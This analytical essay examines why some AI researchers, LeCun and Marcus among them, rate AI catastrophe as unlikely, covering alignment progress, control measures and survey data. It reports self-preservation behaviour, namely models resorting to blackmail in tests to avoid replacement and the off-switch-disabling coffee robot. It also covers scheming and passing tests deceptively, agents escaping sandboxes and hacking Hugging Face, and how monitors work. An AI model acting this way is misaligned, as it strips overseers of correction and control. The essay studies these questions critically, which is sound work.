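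LeCun conceded to the interviewer that how to design or train the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he does not consider it infeasible. He expects researchers to have time to solve it, because he thinks they will build systems at the level of a rat or a cat before they reach human level. He compared the chance of AI doing something dangerous to the chance that your next jetliner will blow up, which is tiny because engineers have spent decades refining jet engines.

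Six months earlier Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, had used aviation to argue for less confidence. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) he puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million flights, but says it took 50 years for deaths per passenger-kilometre to fall by roughly two orders of magnitude. He thinks AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in ten years. There is also only one outcome to check for an aircraft, whether it landed safely, while a general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence. LeCun compares AI to a mature technology, but aviation matured partly because engineers learned from crashes. The first commercial jetliner, the de Havilland Comet, broke up in the air three times in 1953 and 1954 before engineers understood what was wrong with it. The comparison therefore supports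 LeCun's argument only if AI's early failures are also survivable.

LeCun's argument is meant to hold at any level of ability, since a more capable planner would be subject to the same constraints. But it applies only to systems built to his design. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) promised machines that can plan and have common sense "yet are steerable and safe", and by his own account today's language models don't fit that description. His design would offer no protection if one of those models reached dangerous capability first.

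### Training that reaches every weight

Another argument is based on the systems companies already have. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, often many billions of them. In training, software measures how badly the network did on some examples, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the result, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Engineers call this gradient descent.

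In the late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have much more control over AI than societies have over people. Developers can read and change every weight in a network, test copies of it in thousands of invented situations, and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Parents, employers and governments can't adjust the connections in a person's brain, so they have to rely on rewards, punishments and persuasion. Since societies mostly manage to live with people despite this cruder control, Belrose and Pope see little reason to expect a disaster from AI. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, and called it "a tail risk worth considering".

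They also doubted that a network would behave well while secretly planning something else, because the plan would take up weights that could otherwise improve performance. Training constantly adjusts weights to improve performance, so it should tend to dismantle the plan and reuse its weights.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, replied that this cannot be true of learning systems in general, because a person can keep a secret wish for years, through millions of other thoughts, without the brain erasing it. Byrnes concluded that the argument must depend on something about present training methods, and would fail if developers adopted methods closer to how brains learn. Belrose denied that it depended on AI resembling a language model, saying that it needs only some form of optimisation that acts directly on the weights.

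But having access to the weights is not the same as understanding them. Gradient descent changes every weight based only on a score of what the network did, so a network that behaves well because it is trustworthy gets the same score as one that behaves well because it has recognised a test. Belrose and Pope can reply that the second network needs extra machinery, which training should gradually remove, but they had no measurement to settle whether this would happen quickly enough. Nate Soares, a far more pessimistic AI safety researcher, argued in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that nobody gets to retrain the model and try again after a fatal mistake. Byrnes also doubted that control over each system would be enough, because people who compete with one another may use obedient AI recklessly.

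### What optimists inside AI companies now think

The essay appeared before companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks. In such training, the reward may come only after hundreds of steps, and it then gives little information about how the model should have behaved along the way. Jan Leike, who works on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) at Anthropic, worried about this problem, and early in 2025 he wrote an internal memo about signs of deception and cheating in models trained this way. A year later, in *Alignment is not solved*, he reported that the memo's concerns had not held up well.

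Anthropic checks for misbehaviour mainly through automated auditing. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model being tested into misbehaving, and a second AI judges the result. By this measure, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all improved during 2025. Leike's main lesson is that simple fixes work. When models turned against the people they worked for in such scenarios, his colleagues added some example data, practice prompts and synthetic data for the reward, and the behaviour fell to almost nothing.

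This is about as good a confirmation as Belrose and Pope could have hoped for at the present level of ability. They gave less weight to the possibility that this control could be misused. Leike notes that turning Claude into an equally able but malicious model would also be pretty easy. Training gives control to whoever does it, and the method doesn't ensure that they use it well.

Leike does not extend his optimism to superintelligence. He writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. When they no longer can, they will be trying to raise a score on a test that they can't inspect and don't fully trust, a problem he calls unsolved. He plans to avoid facing it directly. In his view, people need only build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it, and that model can then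 work out how to align its successors. Since the model would be no cleverer than its overseers, they could still check its work.

He thinks this automated researcher is in sight, but he also reports that much of a year's work on hard tasks without clear right answers produced little progress, and alignment research is full of such tasks. To get round this, he proposes concentrating on the parts where progress can be measured, and having models try many ideas and replicate the interesting results. A reader raises a stronger objection in a comment below the post, arguing that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model would make the same mistakes and miss them in each other's work.

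Barak rejects the plan itself. In January 2025 he argued that powerful AI would spread through the economy as soon as an expert AI researcher arrived, so the researcher's help would come after the danger had begun. He also doubts that one brilliant idea will solve alignment. He compares it to computer security, which depends on many imperfect layers and on infrastructure that people have to build in advance. He repeated the point in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), adding that AI can help with the work but will not solve the problem by itself.

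Barak wants models to comply reliably with a written specification, read as a reasonable person would read it, rather than act on their own idea of what is good for humanity. For high-stakes uses, he would like developers to be able to get as much reliability as they need by using more computing power for safety, but he says nobody knows how to do this yet. By March 2026, he saw it as a very good sign that alignment was still improving even though models had become too capable for people to supervise reliably at scale. He connects this improvement with the lack of significant *scheming*, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, because developers can use models that don't scheme to monitor other models. He warns that if models did begin to scheme, it would be hard even to measure their alignment.

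These three positions cover different ranges of capability. Belrose and Pope set no upper limit, provided that developers keep adjusting weights directly. Leike claims success for models below human level and a way to extend it to human level, and he leaves more capable models to the automated researcher. Barak's optimism depends on a fact about models' behaviour that he thinks researchers must keep checking at every level of capability.

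Neither Leike nor Barak rates the risk as negligible. Barak writes that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes and that society is not getting ready. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* collects several other views from 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that progress is smooth and no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over, so developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Hubinger's estimate for the next decade is above 10%, though he writes in *Alignment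 remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are pretty well aligned. Good news about today's models has lowered some estimates a great deal, but most of these people still put the risk far above 1%.

### Institutions and ordinary safety engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor would not rely much on alignment to keep AI under control. Their April 2025 essay treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which may transform society, but over decades and through decisions that people make. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which separates them from the capability skeptics, and they have had to insist on this difference. When interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, they responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers won over by the disappointment might not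 have understood the thesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a distinction between capability and *power*, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. The fear is that greater capability will give AI more power, and that greater power will lead to a loss of control. They say that people who worry about superintelligence regard the gain in power as unstoppable and try to prevent the loss of control by giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop more capable AI from gaining that power. For example, a system that can plan a bank's entire business has no power over the bank until somebody connects it to the accounts.

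They expect people to make such connections slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They and their colleagues examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found mostly simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex tool, which hospitals used to predict sepsis, missed two thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Even technologies with obvious benefits take time to adopt. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before factories gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

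While adoption proceeds, organisations can use controls that other fields of engineering developed long ago. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a person should approve every action, since the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a faster competitor. They recommend measures between that extreme and trusting the AI completely:

- Auditors test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards, and monitors alert a person when it departs from expected behaviour.
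- Fail-safes return it to a safe state after a malfunction, and circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a set threshold.
- The rule of *least privilege* gives it only the access that its present task requires.
- Designers make its actions reversible wherever they can, and use simpler, more reliable AI to oversee the more capable kind.

They apply the same reasoning to the best-known story about misaligned AI, in which a system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. They argue that a system would have to prove itself in smaller jobs long before anyone gave it that much responsibility. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, it would be sent back for repair the same day.

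Testing works well against a system that misunderstands its instructions, but much less well against one that understands them and behaves only while being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem". Defenders can use AI to detect it, examine a system's internals, and rely on further layers of security outside the model. These are real advantages, but relying on them assumes that detection will keep up with deception, which pessimists doubt.

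A second difficulty is that AI might gain power without anybody adopting it, for example by breaking out of a laboratory and copying itself across the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure would defend against this as they do against human attackers, so here their case depends on those defences rather than on slow adoption. AI laboratories have also adopted AI quickly. Leike reported in January 2026 that Claude wrote almost all of his team's research code and did most of the reading of test transcripts, work that people had largely done a year before. If dangerous capability will first appear in AI research, slow adoption in the wider economy offers little reassurance.

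*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the historical comparison because effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. A slow start therefore does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes the alternative as *recursive self-improvement*, the runaway cycle that Klainerman doubts.

Narayanan has since allowed for that possibility. In 2025, as O'Reilly quotes him, he did not think recursive self-improvement would be an exception to the pattern of slow change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote given in Seoul on 9 July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He takes the prospect seriously but is not very worried about it. An AI that built its own successor might only have automated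 the tuning of settings, and even a much better AI would have to wait for processes that computing cannot speed up, such as clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years.

That is a good reason to expect medicine to change slowly but a weaker reason to expect control, because a system would not need to complete a clinical trial to evade its overseers. His evidence about reliability is more relevant. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading AI agents rose dramatically, but their reliability, which includes whether they succeed consistently and fail safely, rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can have any two of these properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without a person. As long as businesses discover this limit, they have a commercial reason to keep people in charge.

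In the keynote, Narayanan also argues that people have to fight for control. He said that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned, and that avoiding it will take policy and politics. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, he sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

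Narayanan and Kapoor state the limits of their view more openly than most optimists. They leave out military AI. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what comes after it. In that world, they assume, AI acting alone will not be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. As a test, they predict that AI will not substantially outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If this prediction failed, their case that AI will stay under control would lose one of its main supports.

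Barak also thinks in terms of power, but he argues for humanity's resilience. He says the harm an unaligned system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea might have conquered the world 200 years ago with its present arsenal, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Humanity could likewise survive an unaligned superintelligence as long as aligned ones commanded more resources. This argument makes catastrophe after a loss of control less likely only if such losses are rare. If most advanced AI systems were trained similarly and failed in similar ways, there might be no aligned majority to defend humanity.

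### No reason to resist

The last argument is that intelligent machines will have no wish to dominate, which would make much of the effort described above unnecessary. People fear that they will because intelligent animals often do. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that this wish came from evolution, which favored ancestors who survived and competed for rank. AI has no such ancestry, and on their view intelligence alone does not produce ambitions. Even among people, intelligence and the desire for power often occur separately.

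The standard reply is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and then Bostrom developed it, and Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose success is worth 1 and there is a probability p that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. The robot's expected result is 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − c if it disables the switch first, where c is the value lost to the time and effort of doing so. A robot that maximises its expected result will disable the switch whenever c is smaller than p. If p is 1% and c is 0.1%, it expects 0.999 from disabling the switch and 0.99 from leaving it alone.

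This calculation doesn't involve fear, pride or a survival instinct, so evidence about where people got those feelings does not rebut it. When LeCun and Russell argued about it in public in 2019, LeCun replied that engineers would add a term to the objective to prevent such behaviour. In the example, they could raise c until it exceeds p, or forbid the robot to touch the switch at all. Either would work for the switch, but the robot might still lock the kitchen door, and engineers would have to think of that too. LeCun's solution therefore still faces the difficulty of writing the guardrails correctly.

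Other optimists reject the premise that advanced AI will maximise anything. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* notes that Bostrom imagined having to give an AI a formal criterion for a successful solution, and calls this a relic of a time when explicit maximisers seemed by far the most likely form of advanced AI. Programmers now describe the code they want to a model like Claude in ordinary language, and the model usually understands what they mean. It learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people get coffee without disabling anyone's off switch. A system with habits and a sense of what is reasonable may never perform the calculation about c and p.

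Optimists' best reply is that models learn from human writing what people consider reasonable. But that writing also records how people cling to life and compete for power, and Amodei, quoted in Transformer, says that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from it. This weakens LeCun and Zador's argument, because although AI did not evolve, it learns from the writing of people who did.

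Reinforcement learning adds a second source of goal-seeking. Rewarding a model for finishing long tasks reinforces whatever habits help it finish them, including getting round obstacles. Leike describes the fear that such training would make models pursue unintended instrumental goals and then become deceptive about it. In tests, several models from early 2025 resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, although nobody had programmed them to protect themselves. A modest amount of further training then almost eliminated the behaviour. LeCun was therefore wrong that a drive for self-preservation appears only if somebody builds it in, but pessimists would also be wrong to assume that training cannot change it.

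The two replies to instrumental convergence are also hard to combine. One is that AI trained on human language need not be a maximiser. The other relies on guardrails in a system that searches for the plan that best meets its objective, which is effectively a maximiser. LeCun's objective-driven AI would resemble Russell's coffee robot more closely than any language model does, so an optimist who accepts LeCun's design has to rely on the guardrails alone.

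LeCun and Zador intend their argument to apply at any level of capability, because if intelligence doesn't bring ambitions, more intelligence won't either. If instrumental convergence is right, the danger grows with capability. A weak system gains nothing from resisting, since it would fail, and in the example its c is high. As a system becomes more capable, c falls and eventually drops below p. The reply based on language models isn't tied to a particular level of capability. It holds as long as developers train AI in a way that keeps it from weighing c against p, and they may have commercial reasons to stop training it that way.

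## Practitioners who combine the two views

Whether dangerous AI will arrive soon and whether people could control it are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations of answers. In the table, "soon" means within about ten years. A question mark means the person's public statements leave their placement uncertain.

| | Control will very probably hold | Control may well fail |
|---|---|---|
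| Dangerous AI soon | Jensen Huang (?), Adrià Garriga-Alonso (?) | Evan Hubinger, Jacob Coxon |
| Dangerous AI later | Yann LeCun, Michael I. Jordan (?), Jerry Kaplan (?) | Gary Marcus |

Hubinger and Coxon are the easiest to classify. Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic around the start of September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Hubinger publicly agreed with him, adding in a post that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one. Marcus (2026) reproduces the post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

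The category of people who expect dangerous AI soon and trust engineers to control it has only doubtful examples. Hong (2026) reports in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* that Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, sees a "0% chance" of an AI doomsday. But he is an executive, not a practitioner, and the figure alone doesn't explain why he sees no risk. Garriga-Alonso expects current alignment methods to be enough, but his argument doesn't depend on when dangerous AI arrives. Leike would fit, except that he calls the alignment of superintelligence unsolved. The combination may still be common among practitioners who never talk to journalists.

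### What LeCun's dates imply

LeCun's forecasts sound more definite in summaries than in his own words. According to Digital Watch's summary of his July 2025 interview, he expects human-level AI within five to ten years. In the transcript below it, he says he has "no doubt" that machines will eventually match or surpass people in nearly all domains, "possibly within the next decade". He says he can't imagine even being on a good path in less than five years, and that it could take ten, and probably more, because the work is almost always harder than people think.

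His answer about superintelligence in February 2026, "Possibly not in mine", sounds much more distant than his forecast for human-level AI. He seems to have meant his lifetime, but that is inferred from the word "mine", since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says the question was about the near term. He was 65, and "possibly not" does not rule out superintelligence within his lifetime. Superintelligence is also a higher bar than human-level AI, so the two forecasts are compatible. Neither gives a date for dangerous capability, which could come before both.

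In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun expressed both views within a few sentences. iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that an AI takeover is science fiction and that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, it only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. On control, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people.

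The remark that AI is not smart enough applies only to present systems, so it cannot support a low estimate for 2035. LeCun's forecasts do cover that period, but they allow too high a chance of dangerous capability to justify a low estimate on their own. Suppose "possibly within the next decade" means a 20% chance of dangerous capability by 2035. For the overall risk in that period to be 0.1%, which is still more than he seems to believe, the risk once dangerous capability exists would have to be 0.5% (20% × 0.5% = 0.1%). Doubt about capability would then divide the risk by five, and confidence in control would divide it by 200. Over a longer period the factor of five shrinks towards one, since he has no doubt that machines will eventually become that capable. His low estimate therefore has to depend mostly on his confidence in control.

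LeCun himself has described his optimism differently. In a 2025 interview, he agreed with the interviewer that it came from a belief that language models would never become all-powerful. But he then explained it as confidence that machines will reach human level, which is no reason to expect them to be safe. When the interviewer asked directly why he did not expect a bad outcome, he talked about guardrails.

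The main weakness of his position is that his two grounds apply to different machines. He doubts the capability of language models, but his guardrails are for their successors. If a language model did turn out to be dangerous, his only safeguard would be fine-tuning by the company that built it. Yet after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, he told Forlini that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If dangerous AI arrived within a few years, it would very likely come from one of those labs. His near-zero estimate therefore depends on which kind of machine becomes dangerous first.

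### Jordan and Kaplan

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, at first sounds like a pure capability skeptic. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper *Libération*, Cerf (2026) asked him whether superintelligence was an absurd concept. Jordan replied that it was not absurd but was "a science-fiction term". He was especially critical of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio and now warns of extinction. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make any number of copies and pool what the copies learn, which would lead to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

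At least one part of Hinton's argument looks sounder than Jordan allows. Companies can already run as many copies of a trained model as their computers can handle, and OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. They did this without first working out how the brain learns. Even if Hinton's whole argument failed, Jordan would still need a reason to think the other routes to dangerous AI are unlikely.

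Jordan blames the July hack mainly on bad engineering practice, and says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. This implies that disciplined engineers could keep AI under control, but he doesn't think the leading AI companies have that discipline, and he expects further episodes. His estimate of the risk therefore probably rests mostly on doubt about capability. If he lost that doubt, his description of the companies would be a reason to worry, which is why he has a question mark in the table.

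Jerry Kaplan (not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan) earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, co-founded several technology companies and now teaches at Stanford. In a Quillette interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) asked him how dangerous AI was. Kaplan said the public fears that machines will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity, a fear he called "complete and absolute nonsense". His objection is about motive, so it belongs with the arguments for control. But it applies only to the fear of conscious, resentful machines, and Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch without being either.

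Kaplan also makes a claim about capability when he compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He says AI agents are another matter, and his practical worries include cybersecurity and product liability. Companies now sell agents widely, so the comparison offers no reassurance about the systems that matter most. His low estimate seems to depend on AI's lack of a motive, and that argument would apply whenever more capable AI arrived. His placement in the lower row is therefore more doubtful than his column.

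Jordan, LeCun and Huang all question the motives of people who warn about AI. Jordan describes naive young employees who want to feel virtuous, LeCun blames the effective altruism movement, and Huang suspects "ulterior reasons". If they are right, the warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, but the motives behind them don't affect how likely dangerous AI is to arrive or how hard it would be to control.

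### Marcus and the resilience ground

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who once founded a machine learning company, has criticised language models for years. He wrote his September article after the television journalist Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon, and in it he addresses all three factors. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He does not think they are superintelligent yet, though he presumes they eventually will be. He argues that even if they were superintelligent and had a motive, and people somehow failed to unplug them, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every human being, which he has never seen anyone do well.

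Someone can doubt AI's capability without being confident that it can be controlled. Marcus agrees with LeCun that dangerous AI is not close, but he has little of LeCun's confidence in control. He writes that none of the safety work funded by people who fear extinction has produced a demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as disagreeing with Coxon about timing but finding Coxon's account of "dangerous thought processes" at two leading labs plausible. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) found neither Altman's claims nor Huang's credible. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus said a few weeks later that self-regulation was not enough and that AI would cost lives.

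In July 2025, Marcus recalled in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* that two months earlier he had thought an AI catastrophe likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely". He considered humanity resilient because people are genetically diverse, live all over the planet and are remarkably resourceful. Someone might use AI to make a biological weapon at home and do a lot of damage, but he thought other people could eventually stop such attacks.

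In the July essay, Marcus raised his estimate to about 3% because of Elon Musk, whose company xAI had just released Grok 4 and could not stop it from praising Hitler. Marcus listed eleven conditions that might let somebody "really screw up the planet", among them a very powerful person with worldwide reach, a taste for risk, poor control over an AI, and an AI with a great deal of power that was "not necessarily very smart". His view of AI's capability had not changed, and he still thought Grok was a long way from human-level AI. He raised his estimate because he had seen how carelessly someone might control AI and how much power that person might give it.

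Opponents usually reply to his challenge that a beginner at chess can't say how a grandmaster will beat him but can be sure of losing. But chess players start with equal forces, whereas people would start with the power stations, the factories and the soldiers, so they could survive many mistakes. That advantage shrinks if they hand those things over to AI. Musk hopes to build tens of billions of robots, although Marcus thinks Musk has almost no chance of building even a billion this decade.

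Resilience also protects people better against extinction than against conquest. Killing everyone is hard because people live on every continent, but ruling them may be easier, since colonial empires ruled populations that were just as diverse and resourceful. Permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, so Marcus's 3% for extinction may be well below the probability he would give for existential catastrophe overall.

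### Why two grounds are sturdier than one

A practitioner can consistently believe that dangerous AI is far off and that people will control it when it comes. Holding both views makes a low risk estimate less sensitive to a mistake about either. Suppose she gives dangerous AI a 10% chance of arriving within some period and puts the risk if it arrives at 2%, for a total risk of 0.2%. If she is wrong about capability and such AI is certain to arrive, the total is 2%. If she is wrong about control and the risk if it arrives is really 50%, the total is 5%. A colleague who doubts only capability could reach the same 0.2% by giving dangerous AI a 0.4% chance of arriving and putting the risk if it arrives at 50%. If he is wrong and such AI is certain to arrive, the total is 50%.

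If each of these beliefs has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong in this way, the colleague's risk, averaged over the possibilities, is about 5.2%. Hers is about 1.3%, provided that her two possible mistakes are independent. If one mistake always came with the other, hers would also be 5.2%, and her second ground would not reduce her risk. Both averages are far above 0.2% because even a modest chance of a serious mistake adds more to the average than everything else combined.

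LeCun's doubt about capability and his confidence in control could fail together. If a language model became dangerously capable, he would be wrong about capability, and the model would have none of the guardrails he proposes. He also relies on gradual progress both to rule out a sudden superhuman system and to give engineers time to make AI safe, so a sudden jump would undermine both views.

### Switching grounds

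Having two grounds for a low estimate also makes it easy to ignore evidence. If an AI proves a famous conjecture, a skeptic might reply that engineers will control whatever comes. If agents escape from a test environment a month later, he might reply that they are too limited to do serious harm. Each reply may be reasonable by itself, but the escape weakens the confidence in control behind the first, and the proof had already weakened the doubt about capability behind the second. In the example above, losing the doubt about capability raises the practitioner's estimate tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%. She can fairly fall back on control, as long as she gives the new number. If she keeps repeating the old one, bad news that arrives one piece at a time cannot change her estimate.

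LeCun's statements show some signs of this. In July 2025 he said language models were increasing in power, "but not by huge amounts". By October 2026 he was making an exception for mathematics and software, and software is the skill an escaping system would need most. Over the same period his comparison with aviation became more reassuring. He went from describing AI as about as safe as a jetliner to describing AI development as safer than building one. He may have found new reasons to trust control that were hard to explain in short answers to reporters, but his complaints about the labs' sandboxes suggest otherwise.

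People who rate the risk as high can also switch between arguments. They may say that a well-behaved model is too weak for its behaviour to count, and then treat every gain in ability as added risk without asking whether the stronger model still behaves well.

### Questions that reveal the ground

In a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Lawfare argues that the risk of extinction turns on how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. These remain open even for someone who grants that dangerous AI is coming, so a person with a low estimate should be able to answer questions about each:

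- *Suppose such a system existed next year: what would your estimate be?* "Such a system" means one with dangerous capability, built by today's companies with today's methods. If the estimate jumps, doubt about capability was carrying it.
- *What if it arrived in 2045 instead?* A much lower answer means that the person is counting on the extra years to solve control.
- *Suppose people had already lost control of it: what then?* Someone who still gives a low number is relying on resilience.
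- *What could happen in the next year that would raise your estimate, and to what?* An answer given in advance makes it harder to switch grounds later.

The question about next year matters most because its answer limits what a person can consistently believe today. Carlsmith points out that someone who reasons well and has a low estimate should not be able to predict that better AI will make him much more worried. Suppose he would put the risk at 20% whenever such a system appeared, and he gives it a 25% chance of appearing within ten years. His estimate today should then be at least 5% (25% × 20%).

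Marcus would probably raise his estimate of extinction only a little, since he has long thought that people could survive a catastrophe he considers likely. Kaplan's estimate should hardly change if he is right that machines have no motive, though his exception for agents makes that less certain. Jordan might well reject the question as science fiction, but then his low estimate would rest only on the doubt about capability that he was asked to set aside. LeCun could not appeal to guardrails, because nobody has yet built them into a system of that ability. He would have to raise his estimate or explain why fine-tuning would be enough, even though he doesn't trust the labs to build a sandbox.

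## What surveys show about which view practitioners hold

LeCun, Jordan and Kaplan have explained their views in detail, but most practitioners never give interviews, so surveys are the only way to learn how they reason. One survey asked the same people about both views, doubt about capability and confidence in control. A few others asked respondents to assume rapid progress or better safeguards, and the changes in their answers give some idea of the reasons for low estimates. The remaining surveys asked about other topics, usually what worries researchers most, and reveal less about low estimates than their headline figures suggest.

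### How often the two views go together

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 replies. He took most of the names from papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. Those fellows make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

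| Statement | Share who agree | Academics (average) | Industry (average) | Safety researchers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
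| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Doubt about capability and confidence in control are about equally common in this sample. The wording of the statements probably shifts the figures somewhat. A researcher who thinks AGI is 30 years away but wants safety work to start now would disagree with the first statement. Another who is 95% sure that an off switch would work might reject the word "always".

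Of the four statements about capability and control, safety researchers differ most from the other respondents on the one about turning AIs off. Academics agree slightly more than industry respondents that advanced AI is far off, and industry respondents agree more that AI will have no goals of its own. But only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry seem to have rated the statements, since every average for safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7 and every industry average is a multiple of 1/14. A difference of 0.4 points between industry and academia could easily be chance.

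An appendix gives the most direct evidence on whether the same people hold both views, in the form of correlations between answers. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and those close to 0 mean that two answers have little to do with each other. Agreement that AGI is too far away correlates at 0.23 with the belief that we can always turn AIs off, and at 0.22 with the belief that AIs will be tools. Squaring these figures shows that each answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Agreement that AGI is too far away correlates somewhat more strongly, at −0.31, with the belief that existing paradigms can produce AGI, as one would expect from two statements about capability.

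If the correlation of 0.23 still held when answers were reduced to agreeing or not agreeing with each statement, about 20% of respondents would accept both that AGI is too far away and that we can always turn AIs off. Another 22% would accept only the first statement, 15% only the second, and 43% neither. So about half of those who think AGI is too far away would also think we can always turn AIs off, compared with a quarter of the other respondents.

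Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.42. Field's data therefore make it unlikely that the two views are the same attitude, but people who hold one may be moderately more likely to hold the other.

Field divides his respondents mainly by their views on control. People with the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective believe AIs will have no goals, we can turn them off, and the catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" perspective expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they think technical researchers should be concerned. Neither perspective includes a belief about when AGI will arrive or whether present methods can produce it. Field describes the belief that AGI is too far away as highly correlated with other beliefs, but its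 correlations with the two statements about control are below 0.25, the minimum for his diagram of linked beliefs.

He associates the tool perspective with shorter timelines, but he had asked when people *should* build AGI, not when they expect it. Respondents who want it soon average 3.4 on the off-switch question, and those who never want it average 1.8. Anyone who trusts the off switch has less reason to delay, so the result is further evidence about confidence in control.

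Confidence in control was also lower among people who knew some of the research on it. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field's survey can't show whether reading about the subject made people doubtful or doubtful people were more likely to read about it.

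### Estimates that take strong AI for granted

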